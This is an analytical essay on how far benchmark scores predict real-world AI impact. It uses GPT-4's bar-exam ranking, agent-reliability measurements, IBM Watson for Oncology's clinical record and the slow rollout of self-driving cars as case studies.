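# Inferring real-world AI impact from benchmark scores, and the objections to it

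## From a test score to an economic effect

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks may be exam questions, programming problems or simulated customer-service calls. Developers publish scores when they release a system, and forecasters often use them to predict economic and social change. They reason that a system that passes a profession's exam will soon do a good part of the profession's work, and that jobs, prices and output will change as a result. Critics answer that tests leave out most of what work involves, that gains in real workplaces have been small so far, and that firms and professions take years to adopt anything new.

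Both camps are arguing about the same inference, which runs from a benchmark score to performance on real tasks, a useful product, adoption, output, and finally an effect on the whole economy. The score establishes only the first of these six stages. Each later stage requires a further assumption, and people who disagree about AI's impact are often disputing different assumptions.

### What each link assumes

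To infer performance on real tasks from the score, a forecaster has to assume that the test samples the work fairly, that test conditions resemble working conditions, and that the system has not already seen the answers. Fair sampling is part of what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what people take it to measure. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) objects that people use results on narrow tests, such as graduate-level exam questions, to support grand claims about general reasoning.

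Real work is also messier than a test. Its goals may be unclear, context may be missing, other people get involved, and often nobody can check success automatically. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) calls the resulting loss of performance a "messiness tax" and suggests that it may be constant, meaning that a model that can handle tasks of length L on a test can handle tasks of length cL at work, where c is a fixed number below 1. A constant tax would delay impact without slowing its growth. For example, if the length of task that models can handle doubles at a steady pace and c = 1/8, performance at work trails the test by three doublings, since 2³ = 8, but grows just as fast. If c shrinks as tasks get longer, real performance grows more slowly than test performance, and forecasts based on scores become less accurate every year. The constant is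 the blogger's opinion and not a measurement, so it remains unclear which of these cases holds.

A system that can do a task makes a useful product only if it succeeds often enough that checking its work doesn't cancel out the savings, and only if it costs less than the alternative. The second condition seems fairly safe to assume for a fixed level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of what language models cost to run, cites an estimate that the cost of a correct answer fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23 a year on another. These rates differ so much that neither should be assumed to hold for other work, such as accounting.

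The next assumption is that people will adopt AI and change how they work. Adoption friction is anything other than capability that delays or limits use, such as liability, regulation, training, habit and the cost of fitting a tool into existing systems.

Inferring output from adoption assumes that the AI speeds up a step that was holding the rest back. Suppose drafting takes up a tenth of a lawsuit's duration. Instant drafting would shorten the lawsuit by a tenth at most, and the bottleneck (the part of a process that limits the whole when other parts speed up) would be the court's calendar. Finally, a gain in one kind of work shows up in the whole economy only if that work makes up a large share of it.

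The true effect may also be larger than the score suggests, because a system may be useful for things that no benchmark covers.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in March 2023 and reported that it had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing test for American lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. OpenAI reported a total of 298 out of 400, with 158 out of 200 on the multiple-choice half and 140 out of 200 on the written half.

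A percentile depends on which test-takers a score is compared with. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to identify the comparison group behind OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 scored at the 90th percentile. The exam's administrators publish no percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source for its figure. The figure matches an old chart for the February sitting of the Illinois bar exam, but most people who take the exam in February failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of 710 candidates were repeating the exam. On the chart for a July sitting, the same score is at about the 68th percentile.

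July candidates include repeaters too, so Martínez also estimated where GPT-4 would stand among people taking the exam for the first time. The method assumes that scores follow a normal distribution. The published mean for first-timers is 143.8 on the multiple-choice half, and the examiners scale the writing to match, which gives μ = 287.6 overall. Martínez recovered the standard deviation from New York's pass mark and pass rate:

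σ = (x − μ) / z

Here x is the pass mark, and z is the point on the standard normal curve below which the failing share of candidates lies. GPT-4 comes out at about the 62nd percentile of first-timers. Removing everyone below 270, the commonest pass mark, leaves only people who qualified as lawyers. Among them GPT-4 sits at about the 45th percentile overall and the 15th on the writing. (The paper's abstract gives 48th for the overall figure, but that matches a score of 300 in its own conversion chart, not 298.)

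Martínez questioned the score as well as the ranking. The multiple-choice result replicated almost exactly, at 75.6% correct compared with 75.7% in the original test. The essay marks were less reliable, because the original graders reported no formal rubric and no training as bar examiners, and they compared GPT-4's answers with model answers whose own grades were unknown. The multiple-choice score also varied with the prompt. GPT-4 answered 70.9% of the questions correctly with a bare request and 79.5% with a tailored prompt that included worked examples. Among people who passed the exam, those scores correspond to the 48th and 82nd percentiles.

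The researchers who ran the original test reject Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. The correction lowers the headline score a good deal but changes the speed of improvement very little. Even on the lower estimates, GPT-4 scored at the 62nd percentile of first-time test takers, up from the 2nd for its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

Even if GPT-4 had come first in the country, its score would be weak evidence that it could do a lawyer's work. As Martínez points out, the exam covers general law and not the doctrine of any particular state, and lawyers do not spend their days on multiple-choice questions. The model also has an advantage over human candidates, who sit the exam without books, because it has absorbed so much text that it is in effect taking an open-book exam. A human who passes also has a law degree and ordinary adult skills, such as interviewing a client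 or noticing that a document is missing. Examiners can leave those skills untested because almost every human candidate has them to some degree, but that assumption is not safe for a language model.

### Methods, products and adoption

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor built a general argument around examples like this one in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect profound effects, but over decades.

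Their central move is to separate things that the phrase "AI progress" runs together. Researchers develop methods, such as large language models. Companies turn methods into applications. People and firms then adopt the applications, and adoption spreads by diffusion, the broader social process that may also change how organisations work and what the law says. Each of these moves at its own speed. Benchmarks track the methods, and on this account much of the hype about imminent economic transformation comes from people who mistake progress in methods for progress in applications. Narayanan's slides *AI as Normal Technology*, from a talk on the essay, set the stages out with a suitable measure for each:

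| Stage | Example | Measure | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers herding around the same ideas |
| Products and applications | An AI code editor | Uplift studies | The last mile to a working product; capability running ahead of reliability |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
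| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Uplift is the change in a person's speed or output from access to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor regard uplift studies, in which professionals use a tool in realistic conditions, as the only sure way to tell whether a product is useful. They wrote in 2025 that such studies generally show modest benefits, and show AI helping workers more than replacing them. Results vary, and in one 2025 trial experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI.

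Their case for slow applications starts with safety. Epic, a maker of hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the model was relying on diagnoses that doctors had already made. Higher accuracy on the company's test would not have exposed this fault, because the test included the same input.

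They add that developers cannot speed up learning from the real world at will. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because gathering experience on real roads put people at risk. Much of what organisations know is also not written down, so a system may have to learn it sector by sector, and sometimes firm by firm.

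The essay cites a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of US adults used generative AI. Most of them used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours, with an estimated gain in labour productivity of 0.125–0.875 percentage points. Both ends of the second range are exactly a quarter of the first, so the productivity figure appears to have been inferred from hours of use, not measured from anyone's output. The survey is also more than two years old, which makes it a poor guide to how much people use AI now. Still, the distinction between having a tool and using it is sound. Narayanan and Kapoor gave a sharper example in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in September 2025. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

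However, the same article reports that use of thinking models jumped once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, which meant that millions of people didn't have to change their habits. Better products can quickly remove some barriers to adoption, but not barriers like malpractice law. The essay's prediction of slow diffusion is therefore most convincing for work where mistakes have serious consequences and somebody is liable for them.

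### Capability and reliability

The essay also describes a "capability-reliability gap" between what a system can do at least some of the time under test conditions and how consistently it succeeds across repeated attempts, varied conditions and rare cases. Suppose an agent, meaning an AI system that carries out a task in many steps using software tools, has an 80% chance of success on each independent attempt. Over five attempts, it will succeed at least once 99.97% of the time, but it will succeed on all five only 33% of the time. One success is enough for a good demonstration, but a business that runs the agent unattended needs it to succeed nearly every time.

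Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) set out to measure the gap in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, agents change bookings and issue refunds for simulated airline customers. The team kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found faults in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys. Restoring the faulty tasks makes agents look overconfident, because a wrong key can mark an agent's answer as an error when the agent was right to be sure of it.

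The team adapted its framework from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. It has twelve measures in four groups. One group, consistency, covers whether an agent gets the same result on repeated runs, takes a similar route and uses similar resources. To measure whether results repeat, the team ran every task five times, took the share of successes p, and scored the task as (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, because the measure is meant to be independent of accuracy. An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36.

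Robustness is how much accuracy remains when tools fail, data formats change, or the user words the same request differently. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety covers how often the agent breaks rules, for example by refunding the wrong amount, and how much harm results. The overall score averages the first three groups, and the team reports safety separately because an average would hide a rare disaster.

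Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability rose only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Even the newest models often failed at tasks they had solved on another run, and smaller models were frequently as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Agents coped well with technical faults, yet many still had trouble when someone merely rephrased the instruction. The models' confidence came noticeably closer to their average accuracy, and recent models broke far fewer rules. But on GAIA, confidence became no more useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

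Rabanser and colleagues tested only two benchmarks, with a single software set-up for each, and the choice of measures affects the result. Most models were already near the maximum on two of the three robustness measures. Those two measures make up two-ninths of the overall score, so the flat trend probably understates progress somewhat. Still, if the finding holds more widely, it is evidence against a constant messiness tax, because the part of performance that products depend on has been growing more slowly than the part that benchmark scores measure.

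An AI agent's unreliability matters less when a person checks its work. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten but fails unpredictably can be useful as an assistant, even if it would be unacceptable as a replacement for the person. The paper uses this to explain why programmers widely adopted AI coding tools while the tools were still unreliable.

### Why benchmark tasks are clean

Benchmark designers know that real work is messy, but they leave the mess out, mainly because human grading is expensive. A researcher who wants to compare dozens of models, and to repeat the comparison with every release, needs a computer to do the grading, which favours questions with one right answer. Narayanan and Kapoor give an example from law. A computer can easily check whether a system has sorted a request into the right area of law, but it can't easily grade a legal filing, because competent lawyers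 disagree about strategy. Of the two tasks, preparing filings is the one whose automation would change the profession. They conclude that the easier a task is to measure, the less likely it is to resemble professional practice.

In *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, describes traditional reasoning benchmarks as text-only, easy to grade, and solvable by experts in a few hours. Its benchmarking staff consider this design obsolete because models now do too well on such tests, and they propose dropping at least one of the three features. New benchmarks might, for example, use images, longer tasks, or work that human judges have to assess, all of which take more time and money.

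Designers also choose tasks that sit just beyond the current models, because a test can't distinguish between models that all score zero or all get full marks. So scores on a new benchmark tend to start low and soon rise. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months. Part of the steepness in charts of benchmark scores therefore comes from selection, since tasks that are still far out of reach rarely get charted. In *The real reason AI benchmarks haven't reflected economic impacts*, Epoch AI suggested that part of the disconnect between scores and economic impact may come from researchers having underestimated the pace of progress. Since they did not expect models to do economically useful work, they may have deliberately built cheap and fairly simple stand-ins for it.

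Training on the test can also inflate benchmark scores. Questions and answers leak onto the internet and from there into training data, and an agent with a web browser may look up the answers. Developers also improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Tasks that can be graded automatically suit both this method and benchmarks, so models may improve fastest on the kind of task that benchmarks contain, even if no developer has looked at the test questions.

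Newer benchmarks resemble real work more closely, but they still simplify it. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* observes that GDPval, OpenAI's test based on 44 occupations, still uses self-contained tasks without a messy environment. Benchmarks also leave out many work activities. According to *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, a summary of research comparing agent benchmarks with the US labour market, no single benchmark covered half of all work activities, and all of them together covered only 56.5%.

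### The forecasters' reply

Ege Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, written for Epoch AI, argues that AI's impact so far is a poor guide to its future impact, because most of the future economic gains will come from tasks that AI cannot yet do at all. If so, studying the effects of current systems, which is the obvious alternative if benchmark scores are a poor guide, would tell us little about the size of future effects, however carefully it is done.

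Erdil's evidence is mostly past extrapolations that failed. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne held that computers could do only what programmers had spelled out in rules, and deep learning overturned that within a decade. Economists next described AI as a technology for cheap prediction, which fit the systems of the mid-2010s, but then models began to write prose and code. A 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and could not do omits question answering, programming and mathematics. Erdil groups these with the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI will raise output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu starts from the tasks that language models can already affect, and so describes a future of "LLMs, but better".

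For tasks that AI cannot yet do, Erdil would reason from the human brain, which proves that a physical system can do them. Erdil estimates that AI developers already have about as much computing power and data as a brain uses over a lifetime, at least for most tasks, but lack an equally good learning algorithm. Evolution found one using at most 10⁴⁵ operations, a ceiling set by thermodynamics. AI developers have so far used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰. Erdil spreads the chance of success evenly over the orders of magnitude in between and expects the developers' total to grow a thousandfold by 2030. That covers three of the remaining fifteen to nineteen orders, which gives about a 20% chance. Halving this to allow for errors in the model leaves a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. Erdil considers that too low because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

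The 10% is only as reliable as the even spread, which is assumed out of ignorance. The historical record is stronger evidence, though it is selective. Reasoning from what ought to be possible has also failed in the other direction. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference hoped that ten men could make significant progress towards general AI in two months.

Erdil's reply refutes one common argument, that AI will matter little in ten years because it has mattered little so far. It is less effective against Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect capabilities to keep increasing and are writing about what happens afterwards, whereas Erdil is writing about what AI will be able to do. Erdil also doesn't defend extrapolating from benchmark scores, and warns against relying even on the present rate of improvement for any horizon beyond a few years. The main disagreement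 is over whether greater capability would remove the obstacles to adoption. A firm would have to reorganise far less around a system that could learn the firm's unwritten habits, as a new employee does, than around a chatbot. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the tightest limits, such as law, liability and the pace of experiments on people, lie outside the system, and that no improvement in its design will remove them.

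### What would count against each side

Narayanan and Kapoor's view is hard to refute with news about models. They wrote in AI as Normal Technology that neither a disappointing release nor a breakthrough tomorrow should change anyone's mind about it. Their claim concerns the later links, so the test has to come from those links too. Large gains in output within a few years of a new capability, in firms that had not reorganised themselves first, would count heavily against their view. So would fast, unsupervised use in high-stakes work such as medicine. They also make a narrower prediction, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, which could prove wrong independently of their broader thesis. They concede in a footnote that the thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, where AI builds better AI.

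Erdil expects only small gains from today's systems, so seeing small gains cannot refute the argument. It would be seriously weakened if the AI of 2035 did the same kinds of things as the AI of 2025, only better and more cheaply. It would also be seriously weakened if AI learned to do many new kinds of work, reliably and at a low price, but output in those kinds of work barely changed for years afterwards.

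## IBM Watson: from a quiz show to cancer care

In January 2011 Watson, an IBM computer system, beat two human champions at *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show. Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, recalls that the work took almost four years. By June 2012 IBM had signed a contract with a Texas hospital to turn the technology into a tool for advising on cancer treatment. Watson could find answers in a large body of text and judge how far to trust them, and the hope was that it could do the same with medical journals and patients' records.

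### How Watson answered a clue

On Jeopardy!, the host reads a clue and the first contestant to press a buzzer may answer. A wrong answer loses money, so contestants need to judge whether they know the answer before they buzz. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes how the system made that judgment.

Watson first parsed the clue and looked for the word that indicated the type of answer, such as "country". It then searched a stored library of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news and literature, without web access during play, and generated several hundred candidate answers. A quick filter cut these to about 100. Watson put each candidate back into the clue, searched again for supporting passages, and ran more than 50 scoring programs on what it found.

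One clue describes a man who received a presidential pardon on September 8, 1974, and Watson found a passage about Ford pardoning Nixon on that date. Programs that count matching words score Ford and Nixon almost equally. A program that compares grammatical structure scores Nixon higher, because the clue describes the person who received the pardon. Other programs check geography or dates. For a clue about a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the date check eliminated Thoreau, who was born in 1817, and left Cervantes.

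Watson then combined the scores into one confidence figure per candidate, using weights it had learned from past clues with known answers. It pressed the buzzer only if the best candidate's confidence passed a threshold. Suppose a system can correctly answer 40 out of 100 clues. If its confidence figures are worthless, it will be right 40% of the time no matter how few clues it attempts. If they are perfect, it can attempt the 50 clues it is surest of and get 40 right, which is 80%.

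By 2010, when Watson attempted 70% of clues, it got about 85% of those right. Past human winners were right 85–95% of the time on the 40–50% of clues they got to answer. The comparison overstates Watson's advantage in the share of clues answered because Watson, unlike the humans, did not have to beat rivals to the buzzer in these tests.

### What the win tested

A televised match is weak evidence even of skill at Jeopardy!, because a few large bets can decide it. Ferrucci and colleagues made this point before the match, and their tests on more than 2,000 unseen clues are much better evidence. IBM and the producers agreed to leave out clues with pictures or sound, and clues that the host would have to explain. The remaining clues were still hard, because they involved wordplay, covered a huge range of subjects, and allowed only a few seconds to answer. But every clue had a short answer that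 the producers already knew.

The same paper shows how much Watson depended on having such answers to learn from. In 2008 the team tried its software on questions from TREC, a research competition in question answering. These were also factual questions with known answers, and were simpler in form than Jeopardy! clues. The software got more than 50% of Jeopardy! clues right but only about 35% of the TREC questions. Its accuracy on TREC rose above 60% after the team added components for the new task and retrained the ranking on TREC questions.

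So the method transferred when it was given a new answer key. Cancer medicine has no comparable key, because a patient's record shows how the chosen treatment turned out but not how the alternatives would have.

### Training on doctors' preferences

IBM developed Watson for Oncology, its main cancer-care product, with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. The fullest account is Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a reprint of a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT. The system's recommendations came entirely from a couple of dozen Sloan Kettering doctors, who specified the treatment for patients with given characteristics. IBM nevertheless claimed that the system could sift masses of data and produce new insights, and an IBM sales representative spoke of "even new approaches" to cancer care.

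STAT's reporters watched three of these doctors and five IBM engineers prepare Watson for bladder cancer. For each type of patient, the doctors had to sort treatments into green (recommended), orange (for consideration) and red (not recommended). They got stuck on patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy, because there was no good trial evidence on what to do next, but they chose anyway. Later sessions would add real Sloan Kettering cases, but the system still learned what the hospital's doctors preferred, not which patients lived longer.

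On the quiz show, Watson's search for evidence determined its answer. Watson for Oncology searched the medical literature only for background reading to accompany a recommendation. Taewoo Kang, a South Korean surgeon, said that Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for a patient whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, and supported the recommendation with a study of patients whose cancer had spread there.

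Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, defended the hospital's influence as an "unapologetic bias". He argued that where no randomised trial exists, long experience is the next best guide, and that doctors who rarely see an uncommon cancer should be able to draw on it. That is a reasonable case for a product that offers one hospital's expertise, but IBM was advertising something much more ambitious.

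### The MD Anderson project

MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston worked with IBM on a separate system, the Oncology Expert Advisor. According to MIT Technology Review's *A Reality Check for IBM's AI Ambitions*, the system was supposed to combine a patient's symptoms, gene sequence and pathology reports with doctors' notes and journal articles, then help doctors diagnose patients and choose treatments.

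The University of Texas, which runs the hospital, audited the project after it stalled. According to McCallion (2017), in *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project*, the audit found that the project had cost $62.1 million in four years, that doctors had never used the system in clinical care, and that no other hospital had piloted it. Nobody had updated the system to work with MD Anderson's new patient record system, so its data were out of date. The auditors also criticised how the hospital had awarded and managed the contracts. Best Practice AI, citing a Forbes report on the audit, adds that the project moved from one type of leukaemia to another and then to lung cancer.

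The auditors said their results were not an opinion on the system's scientific basis or capabilities, so the audit can't show that it gave bad advice. IBM maintained that hospitals could have used the system, and MM&M, a medical marketing magazine, reports the company's figure of 90% agreement with experts.

Lynda Chin, who led the project, gave STAT a more technical explanation. Teaching Watson to read medical records proved much harder than anyone had expected, because the records are full of abbreviations, errors and personal shorthand. Her team also had to work out how to test such a system safely and fit it into the working day. Chin called the shortage of data a showstopper. Even 10,000 lung cancer patients are too few once researchers divide them into subgroups that respond differently to a drug, and the project had no network of hospitals to supply more.

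### Agreement with tumour boards

Most published evidence on Watson for Oncology consists of concordance studies, in which researchers enter the details of past patients into Watson and count how often its advice matches that of the doctors. The doctors are usually a tumour board, a group of specialists who meet to decide on treatment.

The best-known study comes from Manipal Hospitals in India. Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues (2018), in *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations*, compared Watson's advice with the tumour board's on 638 breast cancers and reported 93% agreement. Several of them worked for IBM. A 2016 IBM blog post, *Putting Watson to the Test for Cancer Care*, explains how the figure got so high. Watson matched only 73% of the board's original decisions. The board then did a second, blinded review of the cases where they differed, to allow for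 treatments that had since become available, and agreement rose to 90% in IBM's results to that date.

IBM took the rise as proof that Watson had kept up with the science. That may be partly true, but the board re-examined only the cases where it had disagreed with Watson, so the agreement rate could rise but not fall. For metastatic cancers, which have spread to other parts of the body, IBM reported 45% agreement but said that "Watson wasn't wrong", because doctors had overridden sound advice to suit individual patients. If disagreement can always be explained this way, a low agreement rate cannot count as evidence against Watson.

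Results also depend on what counts as a match. Somashekhar and colleagues accepted any treatment that Watson had marked "recommended" or "for consideration". *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies from China, India and South Korea. In the seven that gave full breakdowns, covering 1,738 cases, the doctors' choice was among Watson's recommended treatments in 55% of cases and among those for consideration in another 29%. Watson advised against it in 10% and did not list it in 6%. Counting only recommended treatments as matches therefore lowers agreement from 84% to 55%.

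Watson's agreement with doctors also varied by location. Oncologists at a hospital in Copenhagen agreed with Watson in only about 33% of cases, according to Scientific American, and the hospital decided not to buy it. The oncologists thought it relied too heavily on American studies.

### Why agreement is not benefit

Even if the 93% figure were fair, it would be weak evidence about whether patients do better. If doctors already choose the same treatment 93% of the time, Watson's advice can change treatment for at most 7% of patients. Whether those patients gain or lose depends on who is right when Watson and the doctors disagree, which a concordance study doesn't measure. High agreement may also just mean that the cases are easy. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, a review of similar tools, lists another breast cancer system, MATE, that also reached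 93%.

Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, used a better design. At Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok, they paired Watson's recommendation with the treatment each patient had received, hid which was which, and asked a panel of the hospital's oncologists whether each was acceptable. Of 313 pairs, the panel rejected only Watson's choice in 47, only the clinicians' choice in 19, and both in 28. It therefore rejected Watson's choice in 24% of pairs and the clinicians' in 15%. When it accepted both but preferred one, it chose Watson's 18 times and the clinicians' 14 times.

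The panel defined "acceptable" as complying with the hospital's own practice, which favoured its clinicians, but the researchers, some of them IBM employees, left out cases where Watson recommended a treatment unavailable in Thailand. The panel also never reviewed identical pairs, so it could not catch errors that Watson and the clinicians shared. Such errors were a real possibility, since the panel judged both treatments out of date in one of the pairs it did review. The study is the most informative of the group, but it measures doctors' opinions of a treatment, not what happened to the patients.

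To measure whether Watson helped patients, researchers would have to assign some patients or hospitals to it at random and compare survival and side effects. When STAT investigated in 2017, IBM had completed no study of Watson's effect on patients. Andrew Norden, a former IBM health executive, answered that nobody had run a randomised trial of parachutes either. But the benefit of a parachute is clear without a trial, because someone who jumps without one will almost certainly die. Most patients without Watson still had an oncologist, so any benefit from adding Watson would be harder to detect without a trial.

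The comparison works better where there is no oncologist. At a hospital in Mongolia's capital with no cancer specialists, doctors followed Watson's suggestions almost 100% of the time, according to Nan Chen, a manager whose company was the hospital's majority owner. Matching Sloan Kettering's doctors could be a large improvement there, if the drugs were available and the patients were similar to Sloan Kettering's. But nobody appears to have measured whether care improved, and the hospital's doctors were also the least able to spot a bad recommendation.

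### Unsafe advice and the sale of Watson Health

In 2018 STAT obtained slides that an IBM Watson Health executive had presented the previous summer. KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients* summarises them: IBM's specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" while the company was promoting the product worldwide. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, STAT report finds*, the slides attributed these to Watson's training, in which engineers and Sloan Kettering doctors had used a few hypothetical cases instead of real patient data, and the opinions of a few specialists instead of guidelines. The reports show that Watson gave bad recommendations but not how often, because they give no error rate.

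IBM sold its health data business, now called Merative, to the private equity firm Francisco Partners in 2022. The business was much broader than Watson for Oncology, so the sale is only indirect evidence about that product.

### Which link failed

Watson for Oncology failed at the first step, from test score to performance on real tasks. The quiz had almost no construct validity as a test of choosing cancer treatments, and IBM sold the product without separately testing whether its advice helped patients. The next step, from performance to a useful product, was also weak. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week entering patients' details, and in the case STAT observed, Watson suggested chemotherapy that the doctors had already identified. Doctors in Bangkok could add their own guidelines but saw little point in having Watson repeat them.

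Obstacles to deployment, rather than a lack of capability, could explain why Watson was not used more widely. The system was expensive to connect to hospital records, and in South Korea the national insurer did not cover the breast cancer treatment Watson recommended most often. Even a system that gave excellent advice would have faced these obstacles. Somashekhar also saw an unmet need at Manipal, where the tumour board had no time to discuss five out of every six cases.

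But hospitals adopted Watson for Oncology before anyone had shown that it worked. By 2017, more than 50 hospitals on five continents had agreed to use it, and regulators in the United States and South Korea had not required a clinical trial first, so deployment was not what held it back. Some of what seemed to be difficulty with adoption was also missing capability, since a nurse had to type in medical notes that the system could not read reliably.

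Watson did have some medical capability. Given clean data on a common cancer, it could often choose the same treatment as a specialist. But nobody demonstrated that it could do what IBM advertised, which was to find better treatments in the literature and in patients' data.

MD Anderson's system is harder to judge. Poor management and the change of record system might have made even a good product fail, and the auditors did not assess whether the product was good. Chin's account suggests it was not, because a system that has trouble reading records and has too few patients to learn from would have disappointed its users under any management.

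## Self-driving cars: early demonstrations and slow service

Hospitals adopted Watson for Oncology before anyone had shown that it helped patients. Developers of self-driving cars were mostly more cautious. Their vehicles could handle staged traffic by 2007, but the public could not hail a car with nobody at the wheel until 2020.

### From the desert to Phoenix

DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, held three contests for driverless vehicles. In the first, in March 2004, the best vehicle covered about 7 miles of a 142-mile desert course. In the second, in October 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. The third, in November 2007, took place on the streets of a disused air base in California, where vehicles had to merge, park and give way among cars driven by professionals. Six of the eleven finalists finished.

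That was very fast progress, but the 2007 course had no pedestrians or traffic lights, and two of the six finishers bumped into each other on the way.

Google started its own project in 2009 with several veterans of the contests. One early goal was to drive ten 100-mile routes on public roads without the person at the wheel intervening, and the team met it in 2010. The team could repeat a route until the car completed it without intervention, so the result showed that the car could drive 100 difficult miles but not how often it would fail.

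The project later became a company, Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020. The service expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary of a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety.

### What companies forecast

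| Date | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder: ordinary people will be able to use self-driving cars within five years | Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix eight years later |
| August 2016 | Ford: a taxi with no steering wheel or pedals will be in commercial service in 2021 | Argo AI, the developer Ford had backed, closed in 2022 before any such car entered service |
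| March 2018 | Waymo: up to 20,000 Jaguar cars in the first two years of production, enough for a million trips a day | Waymo had roughly a fifth as many cars in September 2026 |
| April 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive: more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat |

Brin's forecast was off by about three years, counting a service that covered only part of one metropolitan area. Forecasts of large-scale deployment were much further off. These forecasts are not a fair sample of expert opinion, because people remember them partly for having failed, and companies that are raising money or selling cars have a reason to name early dates. But they do show how easily a good demonstration can mislead people. A car that can handle 99 trips out of 100 still needs a driver on all 100, because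 nobody knows in advance which trip will go wrong.

### How many miles would prove a car safe

Average performance is a poor guide to rare events, and fatal crashes are very rare per mile. In the United States in 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven. Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015 without a death. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have a 98.6% chance of driving that far without a death, and a fleet ten times as deadly would have an 87% chance. Google's cars also had trained operators ready to take over.

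Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, worked out how many miles would be enough. Suppose a car has a probability F of a fatal failure in any given mile. Its chance of getting through one mile safely is R = 1 − F, and its chance of getting through n miles in a row is Rⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the failure rate is no higher than F, n has to be large enough that a car with that rate would have only a 1 − C chance of a clean record. Setting Rⁿ = 1 − C and solving for n gives

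n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles would take about 275 million miles without a death. That figure is ln(0.05), about −2.996, divided by ln(R), about −0.0000000109, where R is the probability of driving one mile without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

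The 275-million-mile requirement is the lowest because it allows no deaths. By the same reasoning, one death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two deaths raise it to about 578 million. Even a fleet that was truly 20% safer than human drivers would have only about a 9% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death.

Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how much driving it would take to demonstrate a 20% improvement when some deaths do occur. For 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real, the cars would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take the 100 cars about five centuries. The same test takes 161 million miles for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes, because these are more common than deaths.

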